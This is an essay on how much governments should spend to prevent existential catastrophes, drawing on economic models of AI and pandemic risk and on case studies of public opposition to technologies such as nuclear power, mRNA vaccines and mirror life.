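In surveys, Americans say that society should spend much more on preventing extinction, but they are rarely asked how much. Economists can estimate an amount from what people already pay to avoid ordinary dangers, without assuming that anyone cares about future generations. Most of these estimates are far above what governments spend today, but they depend heavily on how much the spending would reduce the risk.

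### The price of a small risk

Government agencies price safety using the value of a statistical life, which is what a large group would pay for small reductions in risk that together save one life on average. If 10,000 workers each give up $1,000 in wages for a job with a 1-in-10,000 lower chance of death, together they pay $10 million to save one life on average. American agencies infer this value mainly from the extra pay people get for dangerous work. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

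*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies this price to extinction. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head in the United States (about $85,000). The $100,000 is a single payment to protect the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. Spread over the 10 or 20 years in which the danger might arrive, it comes to roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year.

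The calculation extrapolates from what workers would pay to avoid a risk of 1 in 10,000 to a risk a hundred times larger. Jones therefore adds a comparison with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. Americans responded by staying at home and closing businesses, which cost nearly 4 percent of GDP. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. If spending 4 percent of GDP to reduce the smaller risk was reasonable, spending a similar amount to reduce the risk from AI does not seem excessive.

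Jones admits that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount to spend on Covid. In *Existential AI risk*, a reply to Jones, Chevalier (2025) points out that people who stayed at home were primarily protecting themselves. But nobody can buy a reduction in extinction risk for themselves alone.

### How much is worth spending

The $100,000 is the most a person would pay to remove the whole risk. To find out how much is worth spending when money removes only part of it, Jones models a person who divides an income y between consumption c and safety x. The risk of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises, and the person chooses x to maximise

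u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y.

Here V is the value of the life still to come if humanity survives, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. The person should keep buying safety until another dollar of it adds no more to expected utility than a dollar of consumption. Rearranging that condition gives

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × (value of life ÷ yearly consumption),

where s is the share of income that goes to safety and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones puts in values that he considers low: 0.01 for η, a 1 percent risk, and a life worth 180 years of consumption. They multiply to 1.8 percent.

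In the fuller version, the risk is 1 percent over ten years and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP would reduce it to 0.75 percent. Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, or 8.3 percent if the initial risk is half as large. In 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending, the best share averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is zero in a third of the simulations, where the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it.

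These shares are too high to fit the $100,000 he starts from. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, and in his results it lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, removing the whole risk is worth $100,000, so that reduction is worth only about $33,000. The cause seems to be that the model counts the value of life in years of consumption but counts spending in ten-year blocks, which makes safety look ten times cheaper than it is. With matching units, the first dollar in his central case would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend would be nothing. The 1.8 percent from the short formula would fall to about 0.2 percent of GDP a year, or roughly $50 billion.

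Justifying a more modest proposal doesn't require the model. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1 percent of GDP, about $100 billion, or around $300 per American. At $10 million a life, this spending would pay for itself if it lowered each person's chance of dying by 0.003 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.997 percent. Under the pessimistic assumptions of his central case, it would achieve less than half of that reduction. The case for large spending therefore depends on whether the first few billion dollars would work much better than those assumptions allow.

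### What the money could buy

Shulman and Thornley list measures that the American government could take over the course of a decade, including prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, better protective equipment, a network that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. They estimate the total cost at about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. Nearly all of it is for biological defence, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance.

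They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, which need not be an existential catastrophe. Using Toby Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade at about 1 percent. They assume that the whole package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 180,000 American lives on average. Even with the lowest official value of a life, $7 million, and a steep discount of 7 percent a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion. With the assumptions they find more reasonable, the benefit is over $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

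Nobody can check the figure of 0.1 percentage points against experience. It is a judgement that these measures would prevent a global catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of the ways the next decade could go. There is some room for error, because the package would still break even at about 0.06 points on the least favourable prices.

The case for the pandemic measures doesn't depend on the judgement. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have occurred about once a century, and one estimate of the cost of Covid to the United States is $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1 percent to 0.8 percent is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. So the case is strongest for pandemics, where protection against an ordinary disaster also gives some protection against an existential one. There is no record of past AI disasters to support a similar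 calculation, but AI safety's share of the package costs much less.

### Accepting a risk in return for growth

A society can also lower the risk by using a dangerous technology less, or not at all. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who decides on everyone's behalf how long to run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year. The AI also has a hazard rate, a probability per year that it ends the world if it has not done so already. If g is the growth rate, δ the hazard rate and T the number of years, consumption rises from c₀ to c₀e^(gT) and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). The planner chooses T to maximise

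e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

Another year of use adds growth of g and a chance δ of losing everything, so the planner should stop when

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. For the average American it is now about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption is around $40,000. With a hazard rate of 1 percent, g/δ is 10. The planner therefore runs the AI until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

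How soon the planner stops depends on γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how fast additional consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility, γ is 1 and v(c) rises only with the logarithm of consumption. Consumption must then grow 55-fold before the planner stops, which takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent chance of extinction. When γ is 2, consumption needs to rise only 57 percent, so the planner stops after four and a half years and accepts a 4 percent chance of extinction. When γ is 3, the accepted risk is 2 percent. If the hazard rate is 2 percent rather than 1 percent, g/δ is 5, which is below the starting v(c) of 6, and even the planner with logarithmic utility never switches the AI on.

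In a second model, the danger is a transition risk, a one-off risk taken when the technology is first deployed. The planner accepts it only up to some limit, which Jones calculates for AIs that bring different benefits:

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
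| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is above 1, utility has an upper bound, so even infinite wealth adds little for people who already live well. Longer life can add much more. In the last column, AI halves the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. For an individual, dying from cancer and dying from AI are equally bad, so a large enough fall in the first risk can make up for a rise in the second. A planner who would refuse a 5 percent risk in return for wealth alone would accept one of more than 25 percent if AI also improved health this much.

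That conclusion treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones notes that many people disagree, and they would set lower limits. The planner also has no option to delay. If a few years of research could make the AI much safer, the planner would need to compare the risk it removed with the deaths that earlier medical progress would have prevented.

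Economists also disagree about γ. Lashkari's slides on Jones's work, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, cite evidence that when income rises by 1 percent, the value people put on their lives rises by only 0.5 to 1 percent. In Jones's framework, this implies a γ of about 0.3 to 0.8, which would make people even more willing to gamble than the planner with logarithmic utility. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, rely on other studies that put γ above 1.

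In Growiec and Prettner's central case, γ is 1.5, AI raises growth to 30 percent a year and the planner discounts the future by 3 percent a year. The planner then accepts an immediate extinction risk only if it is below 0.28 percent. With logarithmic utility, the limit rises to 45 percent. But risk aversion only partly explains the lower limit. Jones adjusts his utility function so that a year of life is worth six times yearly consumption, in line with American data. Growiec and Prettner instead measure consumption against a subsistence minimum, and their results imply that a year of life in the central case is worth more than 400 times yearly consumption, which is higher than the value people place on their lives when they take dangerous jobs for better pay.

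Using logarithmic utility to keep the answer low, they also calculate that the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year forever to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. The economy is growing by 30 percent a year, however, so it would make up for this eightfold cut in about seven years. The planner is in effect agreeing to become rich seven years later, which is a very different sacrifice from giving up 87.5 percent of consumption today.

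### What voters might accept

Many advocates of reducing existential risk appeal to the enormous number of people who could live in the future. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should not base their policy on this. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, almost any sacrifice today is worth a tiny reduction in the risk. A government that accepted this might raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies, and voters would remove it from office. Cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use for major regulations, starts from what citizens are willing to pay for their own safety, so it rarely justifies spending much more than that.

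They also think little safety would be lost. The measures that do most to reduce existential risk, such as AI safety research and pathogen monitoring, already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and each further measure has less danger left to remove. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance would reduce the total by half a percentage point. If a monitoring network had already halved the second chance, the same laboratories would reduce the total by only a quarter of a point.

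Refuges in which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation would fail the test, because they would save hardly anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should fund them only as much as citizens are willing to pay to help future generations. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year.

The claim that voters would accept this spending is an inference from what people pay for safety elsewhere, and nobody has tested it with an actual tax. It is plausible for the package that Shulman and Thornley propose, which would cost each American about $120 a year, but much less plausible for 15.8 percent of GDP, which would cost each more than $13,000 a year. Climate policy offers some encouragement, since Lashkari puts American spending on preventing climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP, more than the third of 1 percent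 that Jones suggested for AI. But cost-benefit analysis may persuade officials without persuading voters, who seldom demand a policy because its benefits exceed its costs.

### What governments and donors spend now

Current spending is far lower. Chevalier puts the American budget for asteroid defence at about $300 million in 2025, and reports that the 2026 budgets maintained it but reduced spending on AI risk. According to Shulman and Thornley, the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, much of it poorly suited to the most extreme threats. They add that funding to prevent pandemics had not increased much in the following years.

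Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and Shulman and Thornley put the total below $100 million a year. Both figures are surely out of date, but even if spending had grown a hundredfold since 2020, to $5 billion, it would still be a twentieth of the $100 billion that Jones suggested for the United States alone.

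### Why the gap exists

Asteroid defence helps distinguish between the possible explanations, because astronomers can estimate the danger and engineers have shown that they can deflect an asteroid. Chevalier estimates that a decade of American work, generously costed at $3 billion, lowered the chance of an impact that would devastate the United States by about 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. Dividing the cost by the expected number of American lives saved gives about $750,000 per life, a tenth of the value of a life she takes from Jones. This low figure doesn't prove neglect, since people may be willing to pay more for protection than it costs. But in 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find 90 percent of large near-Earth objects by 2020, and at first provided very little money for the search.

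Public opposition cannot be the reason. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, 60 percent of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA, and only 9 percent thought NASA should not work on it.

Safety from extinction is a public good, which helps to explain why most countries spend almost nothing on asteroids and leave the work to the United States and Europe. The problem could be worse with AI, because a country that holds back its own development may give others a reason to take more risks. But the calculations for asteroids and for the $400 billion package count only American lives, so even a US government that cared only about Americans would have reason to spend more than it does now.

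For AI, disbelief in the probabilities is a better explanation. Lashkari raises doubts about the survey of AI researchers, including the effects of wording and some critics' claim that its organisers were already worried about extinction. An official who thinks the risk is 0.1 percent rather than 1 percent should want to spend far less, and in Jones's model should spend nothing. Ordinary Americans seem less sceptical, since their median estimate of the risk of extinction from any cause was 5 percent in Coleman's surveys.

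People may also struggle to distinguish between small probabilities, and feel much the same about a danger of 1 in 10,000 and one of 1 in a million. Chevalier suspects that this limits public pressure for spending, especially on AI, where voters have no agreed probability for judging whether a government is doing enough. She also considers whether people might think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths.

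Pandemics are a hard case for all of these explanations. The danger was not speculative after Covid-19 had killed more than a million Americans, and a yearly chance of about 1 percent is not especially small. The deaths were ordinary deaths, and most of the benefits of preparation would go to the country that paid for it. Yet Shulman and Thornley report that the main pandemic law of 2022 included only about $2 billion in new money for prevention. Congress cut another $2.7 billion when it turned Biden's Build Back Better bill into the Inflation Reduction Act.

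A lack of political credit fits this case better. A politician who prevents a pandemic can't point to the people who were saved, because nobody knows who would have died, while the cost appears in this year's budget. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on natural disaster relief but not on preparation, although the researchers estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

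Shulman and Thornley hope that people who care about these risks can make catastrophe more salient, so that politicians gain something by acting. Asteroid defence has an advantage here, because in 2022 NASA could show the public that a spacecraft had changed an asteroid's path, whereas success in AI safety is much harder to show.

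## How public opposition has affected protective and dangerous technologies

Voters give politicians little credit for preventing disasters, but they can punish them for permitting an unpopular technology. Opponents have helped close nuclear plants, end balloon experiments and cut off vaccine funding, and some of that work might have lowered existential risk. Scientists have held back a few dangerous lines of research on their own initiative, sometimes before the public had heard of them. So even when a dangerous technology was held back, public fear may not have been the cause.

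### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the earth by reflecting a little more sunlight into space, most likely with fine particles sprayed into the stratosphere. Large volcanic eruptions have this effect for a year or two. Nobody has tried it on a scale that could change the climate, and opponents have stopped even very small outdoor tests. A team at Harvard planned to release up to two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon and measure how it behaved. In 2021 the team wanted to check its equipment by flying the balloon over northern Sweden without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected along with Swedish environmental groups. The flight never took place, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. That year the city council of Alameda, California, stopped researchers from spraying sea salt off the deck of a retired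 aircraft carrier, although the city's consultants had found no measurable risk to health.

The Saami Council feared that research would bring solar geoengineering closer to use and give governments an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels; it did not fear the balloon itself. Many American opponents believe that the spraying has already begun and that the trails behind aircraft are chemicals, or "chemtrails", released in secret. According to SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria*, legislators in 37 states have proposed bans on solar geoengineering since 2023. The bills echo the chemtrails theory and seem to be loosely coordinated by networks of conservative activists. *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification* (Hiar, 2026) describes one such campaign, the GeoFight, which uses lawsuits, donations and social media.

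Most state bills to ban geoengineering fail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research*, which argues for allowing the research, counts 70 bills in 29 states in the 2026 session, one of which became law. Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida already have bans. Florida's forbids releasing a substance into the air to affect the weather, the climate or the intensity of sunlight. Nobody was doing this in Florida, so the ban has not yet stopped any releases.

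It is unclear whether solar geoengineering is a protective technology. The Federation argues that it could keep the climate from passing tipping points, such as the collapse of a major Atlantic current, before emissions cuts take effect. But if a country masked decades of warming and then stopped, that warming would return within years, and governments might fight over who sets the temperature. By Toby Ord's estimates, climate change accounts for so little of the total existential risk that even a perfect remedy would barely lower it. Opponents have mainly kept people from finding out whether the technology is protective. A two-kilogram release could not do serious global harm, and its results would be useful whether people decide to use the technology or reject it.

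### mRNA vaccines

The vaccine case has a much clearer link to existential risk. An mRNA vaccine carries instructions that make the body's cells produce a fragment of a virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. To make a vaccine against a new virus, a company can change the instructions and keep most of the manufacturing process. Moderna gave its Covid-19 vaccine to the first trial volunteer about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That speed would matter even more against an engineered pathogen, which could spread faster than Covid-19 and kill a much larger share of the people it infected.

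In May 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revoked a contract worth nearly $600 million for Moderna to develop a bird flu vaccine (The Cancer Letter, *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*). On 5 August it announced that it was also winding down mRNA vaccine development at BARDA, the government's biodefence agency (HHS, 2025). Across the 22 affected projects, HHS cancelled some contracts, including one with Emory University, removed the mRNA work from others, and turned down proposals from Pfizer and Sanofi (Bloomberg Law, *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million*, 2025).

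HHS justified the decision by saying that the vaccines do not work against respiratory infections such as Covid-19 and influenza. Protection against catching Covid-19 did fade within months, but the vaccines continued to prevent many deaths, which matter most in a severe pandemic. Syra Madad argues in *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake* that the decision endangers millions of lives. Nobody can verify that number, because it depends on which pandemic comes next and whether other countries or private companies have made up for the lost funding. But the roughly $1 billion in the two decisions is large compared with the roughly $3 billion that the United States spent on all biosecurity in 2019.

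A committed minority of the public, with a sympathetic official in charge, was enough to end some federal mRNA contracts. About four in five Americans had taken at least one dose of a Covid-19 vaccine, and the great majority of those doses were mRNA. The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025) reports that the decision followed months of pressure from anti-vaccine activists. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary who made it, had campaigned against vaccines for years, although the president had once called the same vaccines a "modern-day miracle". HHS kept its other mRNA projects, so the damage was limited to the agency responsible for preparing for pandemics and biological attacks.

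### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The building around it held in nearly all the radioactive material, and later studies found no clear effect on the health of people living nearby. The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months, and a group of United Nations agencies later estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die from the radiation.

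American regulators issued no permit to build a new reactor between 1978 and 2012. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Italy had closed all its plants by 1990. On Long Island, New York, a power company finished the Shoreham plant at a cost of about $6 billion. State and county officials, with strong local support, refused to help plan an evacuation, and in 1989 the company agreed to close the plant before it had sold any electricity commercially.

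The accidents explain only part of the decline of nuclear power in the United States. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates were high, and reactors were running over budget before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between the start of 1975 and the accident. But the accident led regulators to demand expensive changes to plants under construction, and it greatly increased support for local opponents.

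Stopping nuclear power has caused deaths, because coal often took its place. Our World in Data estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity and nuclear power 0.03, counting both air pollution and accidents, including Chernobyl. The nuclear figure therefore includes the kind of disastrous year that Slovic's respondents feared. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's closure of reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because dirtier air caused more deaths.

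Even a large number of deaths is not an existential risk, and opposition to nuclear power affects existential risk only indirectly. It probably raised the risk from climate change a little, because burning more coal causes more warming. But it may also have lowered the risk of nuclear war, because civilian nuclear programmes spread knowledge and materials that can help a country build a bomb. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Ord gives nuclear war and climate change the same small probability of causing an existential catastrophe, and nobody knows which effect was larger. The case is good evidence that public caution can make people less safe, but it is almost no evidence about whether caution makes extinction more likely.

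### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different species. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. In July 1974 he and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to voluntarily hold off on certain experiments until they understood the risks, and researchers complied.

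The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to lift the moratorium under strict guidelines. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and for many experiments researchers had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. The group still ruled out the most dangerous experiments. As nothing went wrong, regulators relaxed the rules. Companies were selling insulin from engineered bacteria by 1982, and SRM360 concludes that the technology has brought enormous benefits with minimal risk.

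Scientists called for the moratorium on recombinant DNA research before most people knew there was anything to fear, so public fear had little to do with it. The public became involved later, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research at Harvard and MIT while a panel of residents studied it. The panel heard from both sides and recommended letting the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards, and the council agreed.

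The recombinant DNA moratorium is weak evidence that restraint prevents catastrophes, because the experiments turned out to be much safer than Berg and his colleagues had feared. It does show that a pause need not set research back much. The biologists gave up about seven months of some kinds of work, and they might have lost far more if legislators had acted first.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth almost always uses the same form of each. Its DNA is right-handed, for example, and its proteins are made of left-handed parts. A mirror organism would have the opposite form of every such molecule, and in theory it would function normally.

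A mirror bacterium could be dangerous because organisms recognise each other's molecules by shape. It might escape the immune systems of people, animals and crops, as well as the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check. It could live on nutrients that have no left or right form. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) explains that scientists raised this possibility in 1992, but public agencies in the United States, China and Europe later funded work towards mirror cells or their main components. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to build mirror cells and use them safely.

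In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Some of the scientists had been trying to do so. Researchers think mirror life is still 10 to 30 years away. No group is known to be working on it, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026).

The evidence that mirror bacteria would be dangerous is incomplete. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on them, but scientists are less sure that immune systems would fail to detect them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has proposed laboratory experiments that could settle the question without bringing anyone closer to creating a mirror cell. But waiting for proof from an actual organism would be reckless. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*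 that containment may become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Mirror life therefore fits the exception to trial and error for technologies whose first serious failure could leave no chance to recover.

The scientists' warning has had quick results. Several American funders have refused to support work towards mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium. The newsletter GCBR Organization Updates (2026) reports that an American and a Chinese arms control organisation jointly called on governments to guard against mirror life. In July 2026 the White House prohibited federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. But as of September no government had outlawed the work itself, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

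Experts did nearly all of this. There was no popular campaign against mirror life, and in November 2026, almost two years after the warning, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) still explained the basic idea for officials who might never have heard of it. It also helped that the scientists asked people to give up very little. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that mirror bacteria seem to have few potential benefits, whereas nuclear weapons gave the countries that built them an obvious advantage. Researchers can make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs, without making a mirror cell.

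Nobody can build a mirror cell yet, so this restraint has not been seriously tested. Kalra and colleagues expect that some people may try to build one anyway because they doubt the danger, think they can control it or want a weapon.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Some virologists alter viruses to learn which changes make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. They hope to recognise a dangerous strain early and prepare vaccines against it. Critics fear that a virus could escape from the laboratory, or that somebody could misuse the published method. Ord ranked engineered pandemics second only to AI among existential risks.

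For more than a decade, public alarm about risky pathogen research did little to change US policy. In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a bird flu that could spread between mammals. After an outcry, the researchers voluntarily stopped work until January 2013, just before the government issued new rules for reviewing such projects (Yandell, *Regulating Dangerous Research*). The government withheld money for some experiments from 2014 to 2017, then resumed funding under another system of review. Covid-19 drew far more public attention to the subject. By 2023 about two thirds of Americans told pollsters that the virus had probably come from a laboratory, though scientists still disagree about its origin. Yet the rules of May 2024 again relied on review, and Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that they were narrower than an earlier proposal.

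In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) then permanently prohibited the most dangerous work. The policy lists seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. Agencies may not fund research that aims at any of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if it could seriously harm society. An independent board must review borderline projects. Scientists who fail to recognise and report forbidden results can lose federal funding for up to five years. In the National Institutes of Health's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition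 of its kind.

The prohibition has a large gap because it applies only to federal money. A company or private foundation can still pay for the same experiment, and according to the policy, stopping them would take a new law. Other countries can also continue such experiments, although the policy encourages them to stop.

The policy may also block too much research. Earlier rules concentrated on pathogens that could cause a pandemic, while the new ones cover every biological agent. An article in 虎嗅网 reports that about half of the 40 projects the government had suspended since 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. A scientist who wants to know whether a virus could evolve to escape a vaccine might have to create the change that the policy forbids. The policy states that it does not prohibit the development of medical countermeasures and that reviewers should weigh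 their benefits, but it gives researchers little guidance on which work is forbidden.

Even people who wanted stricter rules on risky pathogen research are uneasy about the new U.S. policy. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of such research, thinks officials could apply the policy either too loosely or too strictly. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that it would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Microbiologists have an interest in keeping their funding, but Lipsitch's criticism is harder to dismiss on those grounds.

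Anger about Covid-19 therefore contributed to the same administration's decisions to withdraw money from research that could start a pandemic and from vaccines that could help to stop one. Someone who distrusts virologists, drug companies and health officials would welcome both decisions, while someone trying to reduce existential risk would welcome only the first and would want to narrow it.

The mirror life funding ban also shows that experts and an angry public can help each other without planning to. Scientists identified mirror life as a danger, but the order that produced the ban grew out of the dispute over laboratory leaks.

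### Carbon taxes

Widespread alarm about climate change may not be enough to win support for policies that would limit it. In a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, Caroline Hickman and her colleagues found that 56 percent agreed that "humanity is doomed". Most economists favour a carbon tax, which makes polluting more expensive and lets people decide how to cut back, but voters often reject it. In Washington, a state where many people worry about the climate, 59 percent voted against a carbon tax in 2016 and about 57 percent against a carbon fee in 2018. The French government abandoned a planned fuel tax rise in December 2018 after weeks of protest by the "yellow vests". Canada ended its carbon charge on consumers in 2025, although the parliamentary budget office had estimated that most households received more in rebates than they paid.

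Voters do accept some climate policies. Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991 and now charges more than $100 a tonne. In 2024 Washington's voters kept a programme that makes companies buy permits for their emissions, which raises the price of fuel less visibly than a tax. People seem more willing to pay when someone else is charged first. These votes suggest that a government would be unwise to fund Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package with a separate tax.

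### When opposition succeeds and when it helps

Several features of these cases seem to have affected the outcome:

| Case | Whom people blamed | Who bore the cost of restraint | Experts' view of the danger | What the restriction covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | Researchers and imagined sprayers | A few research teams | Divided | Nearly all outdoor work |
| mRNA vaccines | Drug companies and health officials | Vaccine developers and future patients | Low, compared with the benefits | One agency's work on the whole method |
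| Nuclear power | Utilities | Utilities, then people breathing dirtier air | Lower than that of coal | Almost all new plants |
| Recombinant DNA | Nobody at first | Some laboratories, for months | Uncertain | Particular experiments |
| Mirror life | Nobody | Almost nobody | High, with few dissenters | One kind of organism |
| Pathogen research | A laboratory in Wuhan and its funders | Researchers studying pathogens | Divided | Seven outcomes in any biological agent |
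| Carbon taxes | Oil companies, but also every driver | Anyone who buys fuel | High | Carbon emissions |

Opponents of a technology organise more easily when they have somebody to blame, and restrictions pass more easily when only a small group loses by them. A cheap substitute also helps. Coal could replace a nuclear plant with little disruption, while a commuter who needs a car often has no cheap alternative to petrol. These conditions favour opponents whether or not they are right. They helped opponents of nuclear power at least as much as opponents of dangerous virology, and their absence helps to explain why carbon taxes fail.

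Expert agreement has more to do with whether a restriction does any good. Experts have their own interests, so their agreement is most convincing when it goes against those interests, as it did when biologists gave up their own plans to build mirror cells. Expert agreement can't replace public support when the costs are widespread, and carbon taxes remain uncommon despite support from experts. Advanced AI is a harder case than mirror life because companies already make a great deal of money from it and its researchers disagree about the danger.

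The wording of a restriction also matters. The biologists at Asilomar named the experiments that worried them and let the rest continue. Several proposals on solar geoengineering do the same. In 2023 the Climate Overshoot Commission, an independent group of former political leaders and other public figures, recommended a moratorium on any intervention that risked significant harm across borders, with an exception for small outdoor experiments. Florida's ban has no such exception. *Climate Permitting Works* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, describes Alaskans turning from bans to permits with close supervision, so Alaska may be moving towards a more selective approach.

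A narrow rule doesn't settle what to do about the steps just before the one it prohibits. Biologists agree that nobody should build a mirror bacterium, but they disagree about mirror ribosomes, the machines that would let a mirror cell make its proteins. A mirror ribosome could make useful drugs outside a cell, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to mirror life. At a meeting reported in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), the adviser Gérard Escher argued for clear, narrow red lines over sweeping frameworks that try to anticipate every danger. Narrow red lines are probably the best way to get agreement quickly, but the one for mirror life may have to move to an earlier step as the technology advances.

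Temporary restrictions can also become permanent. SRM360 points out that a moratorium amounts to a ban if the conditions for ending it are vague or very demanding, and gives restrictions on inheritable changes to human genes as an example. The biologists of 1974 avoided this by calling a meeting to decide what to do next.

Seven well-known cases, most of them American, can't establish any of this, because it is easy to find a pattern that fits so few cases with so many differences. Famous disputes are also unusual, because people forget the technologies that the public accepted without complaint and may never hear of the ones that scientists quietly abandoned. A better test would list every technology that caused a public dispute in some period, have researchers record these features without knowing the outcomes, and then check which features predicted the outcomes. Even this test would leave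 the most important cases uncertain, since nobody can observe a catastrophe that a restriction prevented.

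## Whether a lasting technological standstill is an existential risk

Opponents of nuclear power and solar geoengineering stopped particular technologies in particular places. If the same wariness led people everywhere to permanently give up developing new technology, humanity would lose most of what it could have become, which is why Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. Such a world would also still have its nuclear weapons, and over a long enough time it would probably use them. That should worry even someone who is content with life as it is and doesn't see stagnation itself as a catastrophe.

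### A constant hazard

Existing technology gives humanity some chance of destroying itself each year. If technology permanently stops changing, that chance stays about the same, and even a small fixed yearly chance makes extinction almost certain over enough years.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, put this argument into mathematics. If δₛ is the hazard rate at time s, the chance of surviving until time t is

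Sₜ = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δₛ ds).

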